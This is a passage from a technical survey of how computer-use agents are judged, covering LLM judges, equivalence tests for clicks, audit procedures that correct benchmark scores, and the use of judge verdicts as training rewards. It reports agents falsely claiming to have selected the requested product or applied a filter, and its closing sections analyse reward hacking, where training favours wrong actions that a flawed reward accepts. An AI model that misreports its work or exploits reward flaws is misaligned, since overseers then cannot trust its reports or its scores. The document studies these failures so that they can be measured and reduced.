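Any judge should do worse on hard runs, but TRM's 57.4% accuracy is not far above a coin toss. Running TRM ten times raised its accuracy on these runs only to 58.5%, so most of its mistakes are not random errors that a vote would remove. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't help much either. It lowered CUAJudge's accuracy by 0.7 points and raised OS-Themis's by 0.4 and VeriCUA's by 2.7. This suggests that the existing judges often weren't given the screens containing the decisive evidence, a problem that a stronger model can't fix.

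### Why these figures don't carry over to single actions

Precision depends on how many of the judged items are correct, as well as on the judge. Suppose 300 of 1,000 runs succeed. With GPT-4o's recall of 83.1%, the judge accepts 249 of them. At a precision of 69.8%, it also accepts about 108 of the 700 failed runs, or 15%. Now suppose a judge that accepts right and wrong items at these same rates assesses 1,000 single actions, of which 800 are right. It accepts 665 right actions and 31 wrong ones, so its precision rises to 96% even though the judge is no better. It also rejects 135 right actions and 169 wrong ones, so 44% of its rejections are mistakes.

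The two rates may also change when the model judges a single action instead of a whole run. A judge of a whole run sees many results of the agent's actions and can check the final state against a written instruction. With a single action, the judge may see no result at all, and the difference it needs to find may be one checkbox. But it has fewer screens to read and is less likely to lose track of them.

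Judging whether a run succeeded is also different from judging whether an action matches the demonstrated one. A perfect judge of success would accept a run in which the agent recovered from a wrong click, but its verdict wouldn't show whether that click matched the demonstration.

*WindowsWorld* (2026) comes closer to judging single actions. Its judge, Qwen3-VL-Plus, decides whether an agent's run on Windows satisfied particular intermediate checkpoints. On 518 checkpoints from 100 tasks, Cohen's kappa between its verdicts and the consensus of two annotators was 0.867, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa for final verdicts was slightly lower, at 0.827.

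A checkpoint states what to look for, which an equivalence judge normally has to work out itself. A tester could instead write down the effect of the reference action, such as "the meeting is now at 15:00", and ask the judge whether the screen after the candidate action shows it. Someone would have to carry out the candidate action first, and the judge would still miss any side effect that the description leaves out.

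### Trusting the agent's account

Agents often explain their actions, and a judge may accept the explanation without checking it. In one example from Lù and colleagues, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row, but wrote that this was the requested product. The judge had no screenshot and passed the run. In another, an agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when it hadn't, and the judge repeated the claim.

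An experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests that this dependence is considerable. The judge's precision was 64.5% with the final screenshot. It fell only to 60.7% without the screenshot or the accessibility tree, when the judge had little evidence except the agent's actions and reasoning. With both the screenshot and the tree, precision was 62.1%, so adding evidence didn't reliably help.

Sun and colleagues tested a stricter rule about what counts as evidence. VeriCUA separates observations, such as a screen after the action or the contents of a file, from claims, such as the agent's message that it has finished. A claim can suggest where to look, but can't by itself establish that the agent met a requirement. A screenshot taken before an action counts as a claim about the action's result, because it shows only what the agent was about to do. On live tasks, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false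 reports of completion, more than either method it was compared with. The rule was only one part of the system, so the result can't be attributed to the rule alone. For single actions, a simpler option is to leave the agent's explanation out of the prompt, as the *FocusMem* prompt does.

### Confusing similar labels

A judge that has to tell "Save" from "Save as" faces the same difficulty as the agent that clicked the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues' study of clicks found that different models tend to choose the same wrong element. In 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong, depending on the dataset, more than one model chose the same wrong element. Using a different model as the judge therefore gives less protection against such errors than one might hope.

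Two remedies were tested on models that choose where to click. The first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs of a correct element and a plausible wrong one, such as "Review details" and "Pay now" on an invoice. The second added a step in which the trained model re-examined enlarged parts of the screen and compared the possible targets. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution screens, clicks on wrong elements fell from 33.8% of all predictions to 30.3% with the training alone and to 25.9% with both.

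Neither result shows how much a judge would improve, but enlarging the relevant parts of the screen is easy to copy. In their review of 500 clicks, the researchers gave Gemini a clean screenshot, a marked one and a marked close-up. The clean copy matters because a thick box can hide the label inside it.

### Missing small changes

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 in *GUI-CC* to judge models that predict the next screen after an action. They inspected high-scoring sequences by hand and found that many contained the wrong selected item, an old search query or a change that should have been saved but wasn't. The screens looked plausible, and the judge gave too little weight to the details. One model's score for keeping track of the state rose from 21.7 to 38.0 when it also received earlier screens, but the share of consecutive recorded actions that its screens could support rose only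 from 9.1% to 9.5%.

For an equivalence test, such details can be the whole difference between two results, as with the blue and red teapots.

Extracting the evidence before asking for a verdict can help a lot. *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether agents' answers are based on what they saw, has a model record the relevant evidence from the screenshots before a judge reads that record. Agreement with people was 89% to 97%, compared with 58% to 72% when the same judge received the raw screenshots from the same runs. The improvement held for short and long runs. The prompt for the calendar example uses a weaker version of this idea by asking for a list of changes before the verdict.

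Extraction can introduce errors, because the judge can't recover a detail that the record omits. It also doesn't settle disagreements about what counts as enough evidence. In one case from *EVIDENT*, a person and a GPT judge accepted an answer based on search results, while judges based on Qwen and Gemini required the agent to open the city's own alerts page.

Sometimes a large change isn't visible on the screen. In *WindowsWorld*, the judge wrongly accepted some checkpoints when another window covered the real state and the history made the action look successful. It wrongly rejected others when the agent reached the right state and then minimized the window. More screenshots can help. When Sun and colleagues gave a single-call judge more of the final screens, its accuracy on hard runs improved but remained below VeriCUA's.

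### Guessing at effects that no screenshot shows

A judge that can't see the screen that follows the candidate action has to predict what the action would do, and models are still unreliable at this. Fu and colleagues examined 200 failed sequences of predicted screens from GPT-5.5 and GPT Image 2. About 42% failed mainly because the model didn't know how the software behaves, for example what a save button or search bar does in a particular app. Drawing a whole screen is harder than comparing two actions, but both require this knowledge.

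Even when given the next screen, the judge has to guess about files, settings and messages. VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues tested on live software, combines two remedies: it can run code to read stored data, and it can decline to give a verdict. The table compares VeriCUA with a judge that assesses the run in a single call. A false acceptance is a failed run that the method passed.

| Tasks | False acceptances, single-call judge | False acceptances, VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
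|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 24.8% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA made far fewer false acceptances, but it left 18% to 30% of the runs undecided, and those appear in the table as rejections. The runs it did decide were probably easier than average. The answers treated as correct come from the benchmarks' own scripts. Cui and colleagues found that such scripts reject a fair number of successful runs, so some of the acceptances counted as false may have been right.

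In a separate comparison on AndroidWorld, adding code to a screen-only version of VeriCUA let it reach a verdict on more runs and recognize more successes, with no increase in false acceptances. Every additional correct decision relied on a file or an app's stored data.

The same approach would resolve the calendar example. After each click, the test would read the stored meeting and the outgoing mail, or return UNCERTAIN if it could not access them.

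## Measuring how often an equivalence test is wrong

The error rates given so far come from particular agents and software, so they may not apply elsewhere. A team that relies on an equivalence test needs to measure the test's errors on its own agents. It can do this with an audit, in which people examine a sample of the test's verdicts and decide which were wrong.

### The audit procedure

1. Choose the standard (same target, same result or valid step), and write rules for difficult cases before looking at any of them.
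2. Draw one random sample from the actions the test rejected and another from those it accepted.
3. Show reviewers the instruction, the screen and both actions, but hide the agent's name and, where possible, the test's verdict.
4. Let reviewers answer "cannot tell".
5. Have two people label the same actions independently.
6. Report the counts for each platform, action type and agent, as well as the total.

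Many audits look only at rejected actions. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, revised the AndroidControl benchmark by reviewing the tasks that three chosen agents had all failed. After this revision and a switch to box scoring for clicks, Qwen3-VL-235B's score rose by about 15 points to 76.5%. Qwen3-VL-235B was one of the three agents, so correcting those tasks could raise its score but not lower it. The review also missed every task where one agent matched the recording and another succeeded by a different route, which is where matching is most unfair to the second agent. Cui and colleagues checked both accepted and rejected runs, but they favoured the script they were auditing by keeping its verdict whenever their two annotators disagreed about a rejected run.

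The samples should be random because a collection of hard cases gives misleading rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) audits an automatic scorer that flags chatbot answers that make claims about things that don't exist. For one type of prompt, 66.7% of the scorer's flags were right in a sample weighted towards difficult answers, compared with 95.8% in a balanced sample. Hard cases are still useful for finding faults, but they belong in a separate sample.

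Reviewers who can see the test's verdict may be biased towards agreeing with it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own audit, where the labelling form showed the automatic judge's answer.

Human labels can also be wrong. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 agent runs that earlier annotators had labelled successful, and judged 8 of them failures. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang et al., 2026) tested seven language-model judges on agent errors labelled by different annotators. Six were 16 to 26 points less accurate on one annotator's cases than on another's. Either that annotator's cases were harder or the two annotators applied different standards. Having both label some of the same cases would help show which.

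Jin and colleagues also describe four kinds of correct phone action that matching rejects, which could serve as categories in an audit report:

- using a system command instead of an on-screen control, or the reverse;
- reaching the same state another way, such as tapping a search suggestion instead of typing the query;
- clicking another part of the same control;
- choosing a different answer when several are correct.

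Actions in the last category usually meet only the valid-step standard, so an audit under the same-result standard should count most rejections of them as correct.

Error rates are uncertain when a category has few cases. Crayton's scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92.4% of 288 answers, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six types of prompt. With only 48 answers per type, that range could be due to chance. Crayton estimates that detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 30% takes about 292 relevant cases in each group.

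### The ScreenSpot-v2 audit

Yuan and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of 1,272 instructions. Each instruction comes with a screenshot from a phone, a desktop computer or a website, and a box around the element to click. Reviewers had only the screenshots, so they had to judge by eye whether a click outside the box would have the same result as a click on the target.

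The researchers collected the misses of 11 models. Three were the models they had tested on live websites, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters. The other eight were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a weaker model with 3 billion parameters, and seven retrained versions of it. When several models had clicked almost the same point for the same instruction, they merged the clicks, which left 1,036 distinct misses. They tried the procedure on 40 of these and then judged a random sample of 360.

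Each case showed the whole screenshot and a close-up, with the target box in red and the click in blue, but no model name. A click counted as equivalent if it hit the target control outside the target box, or another control with the same function. A whole row or card counted as clickable only if there was a clear convention for it.

| Screens | Misses judged | Equivalent | Not equivalent | Cannot tell | Equivalent share (95% interval) |
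|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 145 | 20 | 119 | 6 | 14.4% (9.5–21.2) |
| Mobile | 104 | 1 | 97 | 6 | 1.0% (0.2–5.6) |
| Desktop | 111 | 1 | 105 | 5 | 0.9% (0.2–5.2) |
| All | 360 | 22 | 321 | 17 | 6.4% (4.3–9.5) |

The shares exclude the 17 undecided clicks, so the overall share is 22/(22 + 321) = 6.4%. It would be 6.1% if all 17 were wrong and 10.8% if all were equivalent.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference between platforms to duplicate links and labels on web pages. A control in a phone or desktop app usually has a single clickable area.

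The share of misses that were equivalent also depended on the model. It was 20.6% (interval 12.7 to 31.6) among misses that included a click by one of the three stronger models, and 2.9% (1.5 to 5.6) among misses made only by the 3-billion-parameter models. A strong model makes fewer real mistakes, so harmless clicks on a label or a second copy of a link make up a larger share of its misses.

Two independent reviewers judged a random 60 of the 360 cases. They agreed with each other on 59 (kappa 0.95). One agreed with the researchers' labels on 58 (kappa 0.89) and the other on 57 (kappa 0.84). Most of the 60 were plain mistakes. The kappa of 0.95 implies that the reviewers put only about 12 in the other two categories, so there is much less evidence of agreement on these cases, which matter most. After seeing these results, the researchers adopted the reviewers' label wherever both disagreed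 with their own. This changed two labels and raised the overall share from 6.1% to 6.4%.

The audit covered only clicks that the box rule had rejected, so reviewers always knew the test's verdict. The 6.4% is a share of all rejected clicks, not of all correct clicks, so it isn't a false rejection rate.

### Correcting one model's score

GTA1-7B, one of the three stronger models, scored 93.40% under the box rule, which rejected the other 6.60% of its clicks. The audit included 33 of its misses, of which 8 were equivalent, 22 were not and 3 were undecided. The corrected score is

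93.40 + 6.60 × 8/30 = 95.16%.

The audit therefore adds 1.76 points, which brings the corrected score to 95.16%. If every accepted click was right, the false rejection rate is 1.76/95.16, or about 1.8% of correct clicks, even though 27% of the rejections were mistaken. The correction is based on only 30 decided cases, and Yuan and colleagues give a 95% interval of 94.13% to 96.29% for the corrected score.

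An audit that also samples accepted actions can correct both kinds of error. Suppose a test accepts 600 of 1,000 actions, and the audit finds that 97.4% of the accepted actions and 25.8% of the rejected ones were right. The true rate is then

0.60 × 0.974 + 0.40 × 0.258 ≈ 0.688.

About 688 of the actions were right, and the test rejected 103 of them, so its false rejection rate is 15%. About 312 were wrong, and it accepted 16 of them, so its false acceptance rate is 5%.

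### The general formula

If a later batch of actions has no audit of its own, the team can reuse these two rates. Let t be the true share of right actions, a the share the test accepts, r the false rejection rate and f the false acceptance rate. The test accepts most of the right actions and a few of the wrong ones:

a = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)f.

Solving for t gives

t = (a − f) / (1 − r − f).

With a = 0.60, f = 0.05 and r = 0.15, the true rate is 0.55/0.80 = 0.6875, which matches the direct calculation. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

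As they point out, the uncorrected score can be too high or too low. It is too high when the true rate is below f/(f + r), which is 25% in this example, and too low when the true rate is above that. The test can also shift two agents' scores by different amounts, even when its error rates are the same for both. An agent that is right 68.75% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 45%. The gap between them shrinks from 18.75 points to 15, but their order stays the same.

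The two error rates are estimates, so the corrected score is less certain than the original. Suppose the error rates come from 100 right and 100 wrong actions, and the test has scored 1,000 new ones. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected rate of 68.75% a margin of about 7.3 points either way. About two-thirds of the variance comes from estimating the false rejection rate, so labelling 156 right actions and 44 wrong ones instead would reduce the margin to about 6.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each first to choose the split.

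With too few labels, the formula can give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic check that flagged no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. The formula could not recover any of them because there were no flags to scale up. The paper also warns against mixing units. An error rate measured on whole runs, for example, can't correct a score for single steps.

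### Rates measured on another model

Reusing one model's rates for another saves labelling but can introduce large errors. Applying the stronger models' 20.6% to Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which missed the box on 25% of instructions, would raise its score by 5.2 points, from 75.0% to 80.2%. In the audit of its own misses, only 2 of the 99 decided cases were equivalent clicks, which gives a rise of 0.5 points. Applying the overall 6.4% to GTA1-7B would add 0.4 points instead of 1.76.

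A small denominator, 1 − r − f, can make this worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. The denominator was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but it came out 12.7 points less accurate in the raw verdicts and 33 points less accurate after a correction that used the same error rates for both models. Using separate rates for each model brought the estimated difference close to zero, but with an interval of more than 50 points either way.

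On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judge's quality didn't differ clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates for each model before deciding whether to share them.

The same advice applies to equivalence tests. A false rejection rate measured on an agent that always clicks would probably underestimate the rate for an agent that tends to use keyboard shortcuts.

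### Errors over a whole run

Even a low false rejection rate fails many runs when every step has to match, as in AITW's complete score. If the test wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps and the errors are independent, a correct run of eight steps passes with probability

0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66.

The test therefore fails about a third of the correct runs. To pass 90% of them, it would need a false rejection rate of at most 1.3% per step.

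More runs would pass if the errors clustered in a few of them. If all the false rejections fell in the same 5% of runs, 95% of correct runs would pass. The lowest possible pass rate is 60%, which would occur if no run had more than one false rejection. This is close to the 66% estimated by assuming independent errors. The per-step rate alone doesn't determine the actual pass rate within this range, so the team should also audit some complete runs.

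The test's errors make longer routes more likely to fail. If two agents always act correctly but one takes 8 steps and the other 12, they pass 66% and 54% of their runs respectively. The 12-point gap comes from the length of their routes, not from a difference in how often they make mistakes.

False acceptances matter less under this rule, because a bad run passes only if the test accepts every wrong step. With both error rates at 5%, an eight-step run with one wrong step passes about 3.5% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁷).

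### Bias and noise

An error in the test biases a model's score in the same direction every time someone repeats the evaluation. Scores also vary because of chance in training and in the choice of test items. Yuan and colleagues compared the size of all three effects on ScreenSpot-v2.

| Source | Size on ScreenSpot-v2 | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Up to 1.3 points with one recipe, 2.6 with another | More training runs |
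| Choice of test items | 1.3 to 1.5 points either way on the gap between two strong models | More items |
| Equivalent clicks rejected by the box rule | 0.2 to 1.8 points, depending on the model | A rule that credits those clicks |

A training seed is the number that sets the random choices made during training. The second recipe beat the first by 1.42 points with one seed and lost by the same margin with another, and both differences were statistically significant. Seeds don't always matter this much. In *WinDOM* (2026), three training runs of another click model differed by 0.6 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and 0.4 on a desktop benchmark, and repeated evaluations of one trained model gave identical scores.

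These effects are as large as the differences researchers report. Yuan and colleagues found 58 comparisons on ScreenSpot-v2 between a new model and the strongest earlier model of the same size. The median gap was 1.15 points. The new model led in 38 comparisons, but in 21 of those its lead was no bigger than the 1.42-point difference that had reversed with the seed. None of the 29 papers they reviewed reported how much scores on this benchmark varied between training runs.

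Adding more test items would narrow the interval around GTA1-7B's 93.40%, but the score would still leave out its correct clicks outside the box.

### Which rankings the correction can settle

A correction changes the gap between two models only if it adds more to one score than to the other. The table gives some of the gaps before and after correction. The intervals cover uncertainty from the audit but not from the choice of test items.

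| Pair | Gap under the box rule | Corrected gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B over Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.22 | 2.70 (1.60 to 3.70) |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B over GTA1-7B | 2.91 | 1.70 (0.46 to 2.90) |
| GTA1-7B over Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.31 | 0.99 (−0.19 to 2.21) |
| Two retrained 3B models, same recipe | 0.24 | −0.48 (−1.36 to 0.17) |

The correction does not change the broad ranking. All three stronger models are still at least about 12 points ahead of the 3-billion-parameter ones. UI-Venus also stays ahead of Qwen3-VL, even after a rough allowance for the choice of test items.

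Its lead over GTA1-7B is less secure than it looks in the table. The choice of items adds an uncertainty of about 1.3 points either way, and the audit adds about 1.2. If the two are independent, they combine to about 1.8 points, slightly more than the corrected lead of 1.7.

Three pairs of 3-billion-parameter models, including the pair in the last row, swapped order after correction. The two models in each pair had been within 0.8 points of each other, and the corrected interval for each difference includes zero. The audit therefore casts doubt on the old order of these pairs but doesn't establish a new one.

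A larger audit wouldn't be enough to rank GTA1-7B and Qwen3-VL. Even with perfect labels for every miss, the choice of test instructions would leave an uncertainty of about 1.5 points in the 1-point gap between them. If the gap stayed the same, ranking them would take roughly 3,100 instructions instead of 1,272.

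## Using the verdict as a training reward

An audit can correct a wrong score afterwards, but errors are harder to undo in training, where each verdict becomes a reward that changes how the agent acts from then on.

### One group of eight attempts

A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). At each recorded step, the agent proposes several actions and the equivalence test gives each one a reward. The method then computes each action's advantage:

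advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation.

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the person clicked the magnifier icon. In eight attempts, the agent clicks the icon twice, presses Enter twice, which has the same effect on this page, and clicks an advert four times. Exact matching rewards only the two icon clicks. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, so each icon click gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each other attempt gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

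| Attempts | Exact matching | Equivalents credited |
|---|---|---|
| Two clicks on the icon | +1.73 | +1 |
| Two presses of Enter | −0.58 | +1 |
| Four clicks on an advert | −0.58 | −1 |

Exact matching discourages pressing Enter as strongly as clicking the advert. It also discourages the advert less than it should.

Under exact matching, if all eight attempts press Enter, every reward and advantage is 0, and the agent learns nothing from the group. This does little harm, because crediting Enter would also make all eight rewards equal and teach the agent nothing. Exact matching does more harm when four attempts press Enter and four click the advert. The agent again learns nothing, whereas crediting Enter would give the right actions an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

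A group can also give a misleading signal when every attempt in it works. If one attempt clicks the icon, as the person in the recording did, and the other seven press Enter, the click gets +2.65 and each press gets −0.38. Training then pushes the agent towards that person's habits.

### Partly verifiable rewards

*GUI-Libra* calls a reward partially verifiable when a match shows that an action is valid but a mismatch doesn't show that it is invalid. Its three-action example, mentioned earlier, compares two agents in a single state:

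| | Demonstrated action | Other valid action | Invalid action | Matching score | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 70% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Second agent | 40% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% |

The second agent earns twice the reward and fails five times as often. An agent trained in this one state for long enough should still end up taking the demonstrated action, which is valid.

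For longer tasks, where the danger is greater, *GUI-Libra* gives a lower bound on the chance of success:

success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η).

H is the maximum number of steps. M is how often the agent takes the demonstrated action on recorded screens, and η is how often it takes another valid one. C is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the agent visits a state to how often the demonstrations do. The bound assumes that a run fails only if it contains an invalid action, and that the agent never reaches a state missing from the recordings.

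For a ten-step task with C = 1, M = 0.70 and η = 0.29, success is at least 90%. With C = 2 and 95% of actions valid, the lower bound is 1 − 10 × 2 × 0.05 = 0, so it guarantees nothing. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why a matching score can mislead than for predicting success. Matching measures M but not η, so a score can rise because the agent makes fewer mistakes or only because it chooses the demonstrated action where it used to choose a valid alternative.

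The definition also assumes that a match is always right, which real rewards don't guarantee. *GUI-Libra*'s reward accepts typed text with a word-level F1 above 0.5, so the search for flights to Austin would pass even if the person had searched for flights to Boston. *GUI-Libra* also estimates that about 20% of AndroidControl's steps have errors in the action type or coordinates, and filters its training data to remove such steps.

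### A penalty for drifting, and weaker negative updates

*GUI-Libra*'s remedy has two parts. The first is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent's action probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, already trained on demonstrations. The penalty doesn't reward pressing Enter, but it limits how far training can push the agent away from doing so.

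The second part multiplies negative advantages by

λ = min(λ₀ + κp, 1),

where p is the share of the group that matched the demonstration. If few attempts match, the agent may have found a valid alternative, so the method is more cautious about discouraging the rest. For the 4-billion-parameter (4B) model, λ₀ is 0.5 and κ is 1.5. In the search example, p is 0.25, so λ is 0.875 and the presses of Enter get −0.51 instead of −0.58. The clicks on the advert get the same reduction, because the method can't tell the two apart.

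The settings for the 3B model, 0.9 and 0.5, leave this group unchanged. With eight attempts per group, they weaken the negative updates only when exactly one attempt matches, and then by less than 4%.

The ablations, which add or remove one part at a time, used 115 live phone tasks from AndroidWorld:

| Comparison | Tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, 3B model | 25 | 29 |
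| KL penalty, 3B model with a simpler first training stage | 20 | 24 |
| Weaker negative updates, 4B model | 45 | 49 |

Each change gained four tasks, which could easily be chance. With a penalty ten times as strong, the 3B model completed 25 tasks, the same as with no penalty, and at fifty times it completed 23. The weaker updates have some further support from WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of web tasks, where they raised success from 22.2% to 24.4%, averaged over four evaluations.

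Another comparison is harder to reconcile with the theory. When every negative update was weakened by a constant 10% or 25%, the 3B model completed 23 and 22 tasks respectively, compared with 29 for the standard version. *GUI-Libra* presents this as support for adapting the factor to each group. But the 3B model's adaptive settings barely weaken its negative updates, so the result could equally mean that this model does better when those updates stay close to full strength.

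The training curves are stronger evidence for the KL penalty. The training reward rose by about the same amount with and without the penalty, but without it, performance on both recorded and live tasks got noticeably worse. Across saved versions of the models, the correlation between step score and live success was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. The penalty therefore seems to make the step score a better guide to which version to keep, even if its effect on the final success rate is uncertain.

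### Crediting equivalent clicks

In October 2026, Yuan and colleagues tested the more direct remedy, rewarding the equivalent actions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,589 single-click instructions from Gitea. Using their outcome maps, they found that 313 of these had at least one element equivalent to the target. One reward accepted only clicks in the target's box, and another also accepted clicks in the boxes of its equivalents. A third version combined the box reward with *GUI-Libra*'s remedy. They trained each version with three seeds and kept the data and other settings the same.

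The second reward was a good substitute for carrying out every click. It agreed with the probe on 98.6% of 14,727 clicks on held-out pages, and only five clicks with the right result landed outside every rewarded box.

| Test set | Untrained | Box reward | Equivalents credited | *GUI-Libra* remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitea, new page layouts | 78.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% | 84.8% |
| Oscar | 91.0% | 89.6% | 89.7% | 90.0% |
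| ScreenSpot-v2 | 75.0% | 80.5% | 80.4% | 80.9% |
| Mind2Web | 83.7% | 86.5% | 86.7% | 86.7% |

On every test set, the average difference between the first two rewards was less than a quarter of a point. Which one scored higher varied by seed. These are the two recipes whose order on ScreenSpot-v2 reversed with the seed.

To explain the lack of improvement, Yuan and colleagues examined 96 held-out instructions that each matched several elements with the same result. The untrained model already reached the right result on 92% of them, and every trained model reached it on all 96. All the trained models chose the annotated copy only 27% to 29% of the time, about what random choice among three or four copies would give, so the models trained with the box reward had not learned to avoid the equivalent copies.

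The box reward is noisy on these instructions because the agent can't predict which copy the annotator boxed. Clicking a copy is sometimes rewarded and clicking an unrelated button never is, so clicking any of the copies still gets more reward on average.

The researchers attribute the result to a ceiling in the test, which left the richer reward almost nothing to improve. They don't conclude that such a reward can never help. They used a small model, trained only a limited set of added weights, and stopped after about 400 updates. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might use the extra credit differently.

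Their version of *GUI-Libra*'s remedy also used different settings from the original. They report that the paper gives no values for λ₀ and κ, and set both to 0.5, but *GUI-Libra*'s appendix lists values for each model. In the search example, their settings would shrink the negative advantages by 37.5%, far more than any of the listed settings would. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the general idea, but not of the method as published.

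### Why longer tasks may differ

The two papers don't contradict each other, because *GUI-Libra* mainly studies multi-step tasks. Its own single-click experiment showed steady improvement and no later collapse, even without the KL penalty. Scores on two click benchmarks were also highly correlated across saved versions, at about 0.98 without the penalty.

One reason for the difference is that the people who record demonstrations can have consistent preferences. An annotator's choice among four identical links is close to random, but demonstrators may nearly always submit a search by clicking the magnifier icon. Exact matching then penalizes the agent for pressing Enter in every search task, and the penalties don't average out. The click experiment couldn't show this effect because all its actions were clicks.

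Another reason is that a single-click test ends after the click, while in a longer task the agent has to continue from wherever its action led. If the icon fails to load on some website, an agent that kept both habits can press Enter instead, but one that has unlearned Enter may be stuck.

A reward that accepts any useful step appears to work slightly better on live websites than one that requires a match with the action taken in a successful run. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B to use websites with each kind of reward, on the same states from successful runs. A language model judged whether a step was useful. Success on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites, rose from 27.5% before training to 34.7% with matching, and to 36.6% and 36.8% with two different judges.

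Most of the gain over the untrained model came from training itself, and the judges added only about two points. The judges also applied the valid-step standard, so the result doesn't show what crediting only same-effect actions would do.

Using failed runs brought a larger benefit. A judge can score states from failed runs, but matching can't, because they have no verified reference action. When He and colleagues included these states, success on WebVoyager rose to 42.4%. But on Online-Mind2Web, another set of live web tasks, the model trained by matching did slightly better, at 29.9% against 28.8%.

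### When wrong actions earn rewards

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. It can result from a flaw in the reward or a gap in the environment, such as a bug that lets the agent skip the task. An equivalence test that accepts wrong actions is a flaw in the reward.

Random false acceptances are fairly harmless. In the earlier audit example, the test accepted 85% of right actions and 5% of wrong ones. If its errors were random, a right action would earn an average reward of 0.85 and a wrong one 0.05, so training would still favour right actions.

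Most tests make the same mistakes repeatedly. Android in the Wild's 14% distance rule always accepts a tap on the next row of a list if the rows are small enough. That tap earns the same reward as the right one, so training doesn't teach the agent to prefer the right row. If the wrong tap is easier to find, the agent may settle on it.

Training also changes the share of wrong actions that the test accepts. The audit example had 312 wrong actions, of which the test accepted 16. Suppose training eliminates 90% of the 296 that the test caught and none of the 16 it missed. About 46 wrong actions remain, and the test accepts 35% of them instead of 5%. This would happen even if the agent took the accepted mistakes no more often than before, but it would probably take them more often because their advantages are often positive.

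Hard steps carry an additional risk because GRPO gives the largest advantages to rare successes, and on a step the agent can't yet do, the only apparent success may be a false acceptance. If all eight attempts are wrong and the test accepts one, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65. In a group where four attempts are right and the test makes no errors, each right attempt gets only +1.

Partial credit can have a similar effect. The reward in *HiconAgent* (2025) gives one point for a well-formed answer, one for the right action type, and 1 − d for a click at distance d from the recorded one. On the settings screen, the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth switches are 226 pixels apart. If d is measured as a fraction of a screen 2,400 pixels high, an agent that switches off Wi-Fi when the demonstration switched off Bluetooth earns 2.91 points out of 3.

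If four attempts click the Bluetooth switch and four click the Wi-Fi switch, dividing by the standard deviation turns the small difference in reward into +1 for Bluetooth and −1 for Wi-Fi, the same values an all-or-nothing reward would give. If four attempts click Wi-Fi and the other four press Back, which earns only the point for format, the Wi-Fi clicks get +1, so the agent learns to switch off the wrong setting. An all-or-nothing reward would give no signal in this case, because all eight attempts would score the same.

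Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BTL-UI*, reward an action only if both its type and its arguments are right. They say that giving separate credit for each causes reward hacking and keeps agents from understanding the available actions. They give this as a reason for their design, not as an experimental result, but the mechanism is plausible. Clicks make up about 60% of the steps in *GUI-Libra*'s data, so an agent that always clicked somewhere would earn the credit for action type on most steps.

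In the nearest documented case with step rewards, *GUI-Libra* trained an agent without the KL penalty, and its reward rose while its performance fell. The paper describes this as a form of reward hacking, but the curves don't show whether the agent exploited false acceptances or overfit to the demonstrated actions. Finding out would require auditing the actions that earned rewards late in training.

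Language-model judges raise the same concern. In a comparison of two judges by He and colleagues, one gave an average reward of about 0.5 and the other more than 0.7, yet the resulting agents performed almost equally well. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a judge that is equally generous to every action does little harm. A judge that consistently accepts one kind of mistake is more dangerous. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider rewards based on observable evidence, such as box matches and judges' verdicts, easier to audit than free-form preference labels, but they don't assume that such rewards can't be exploited.

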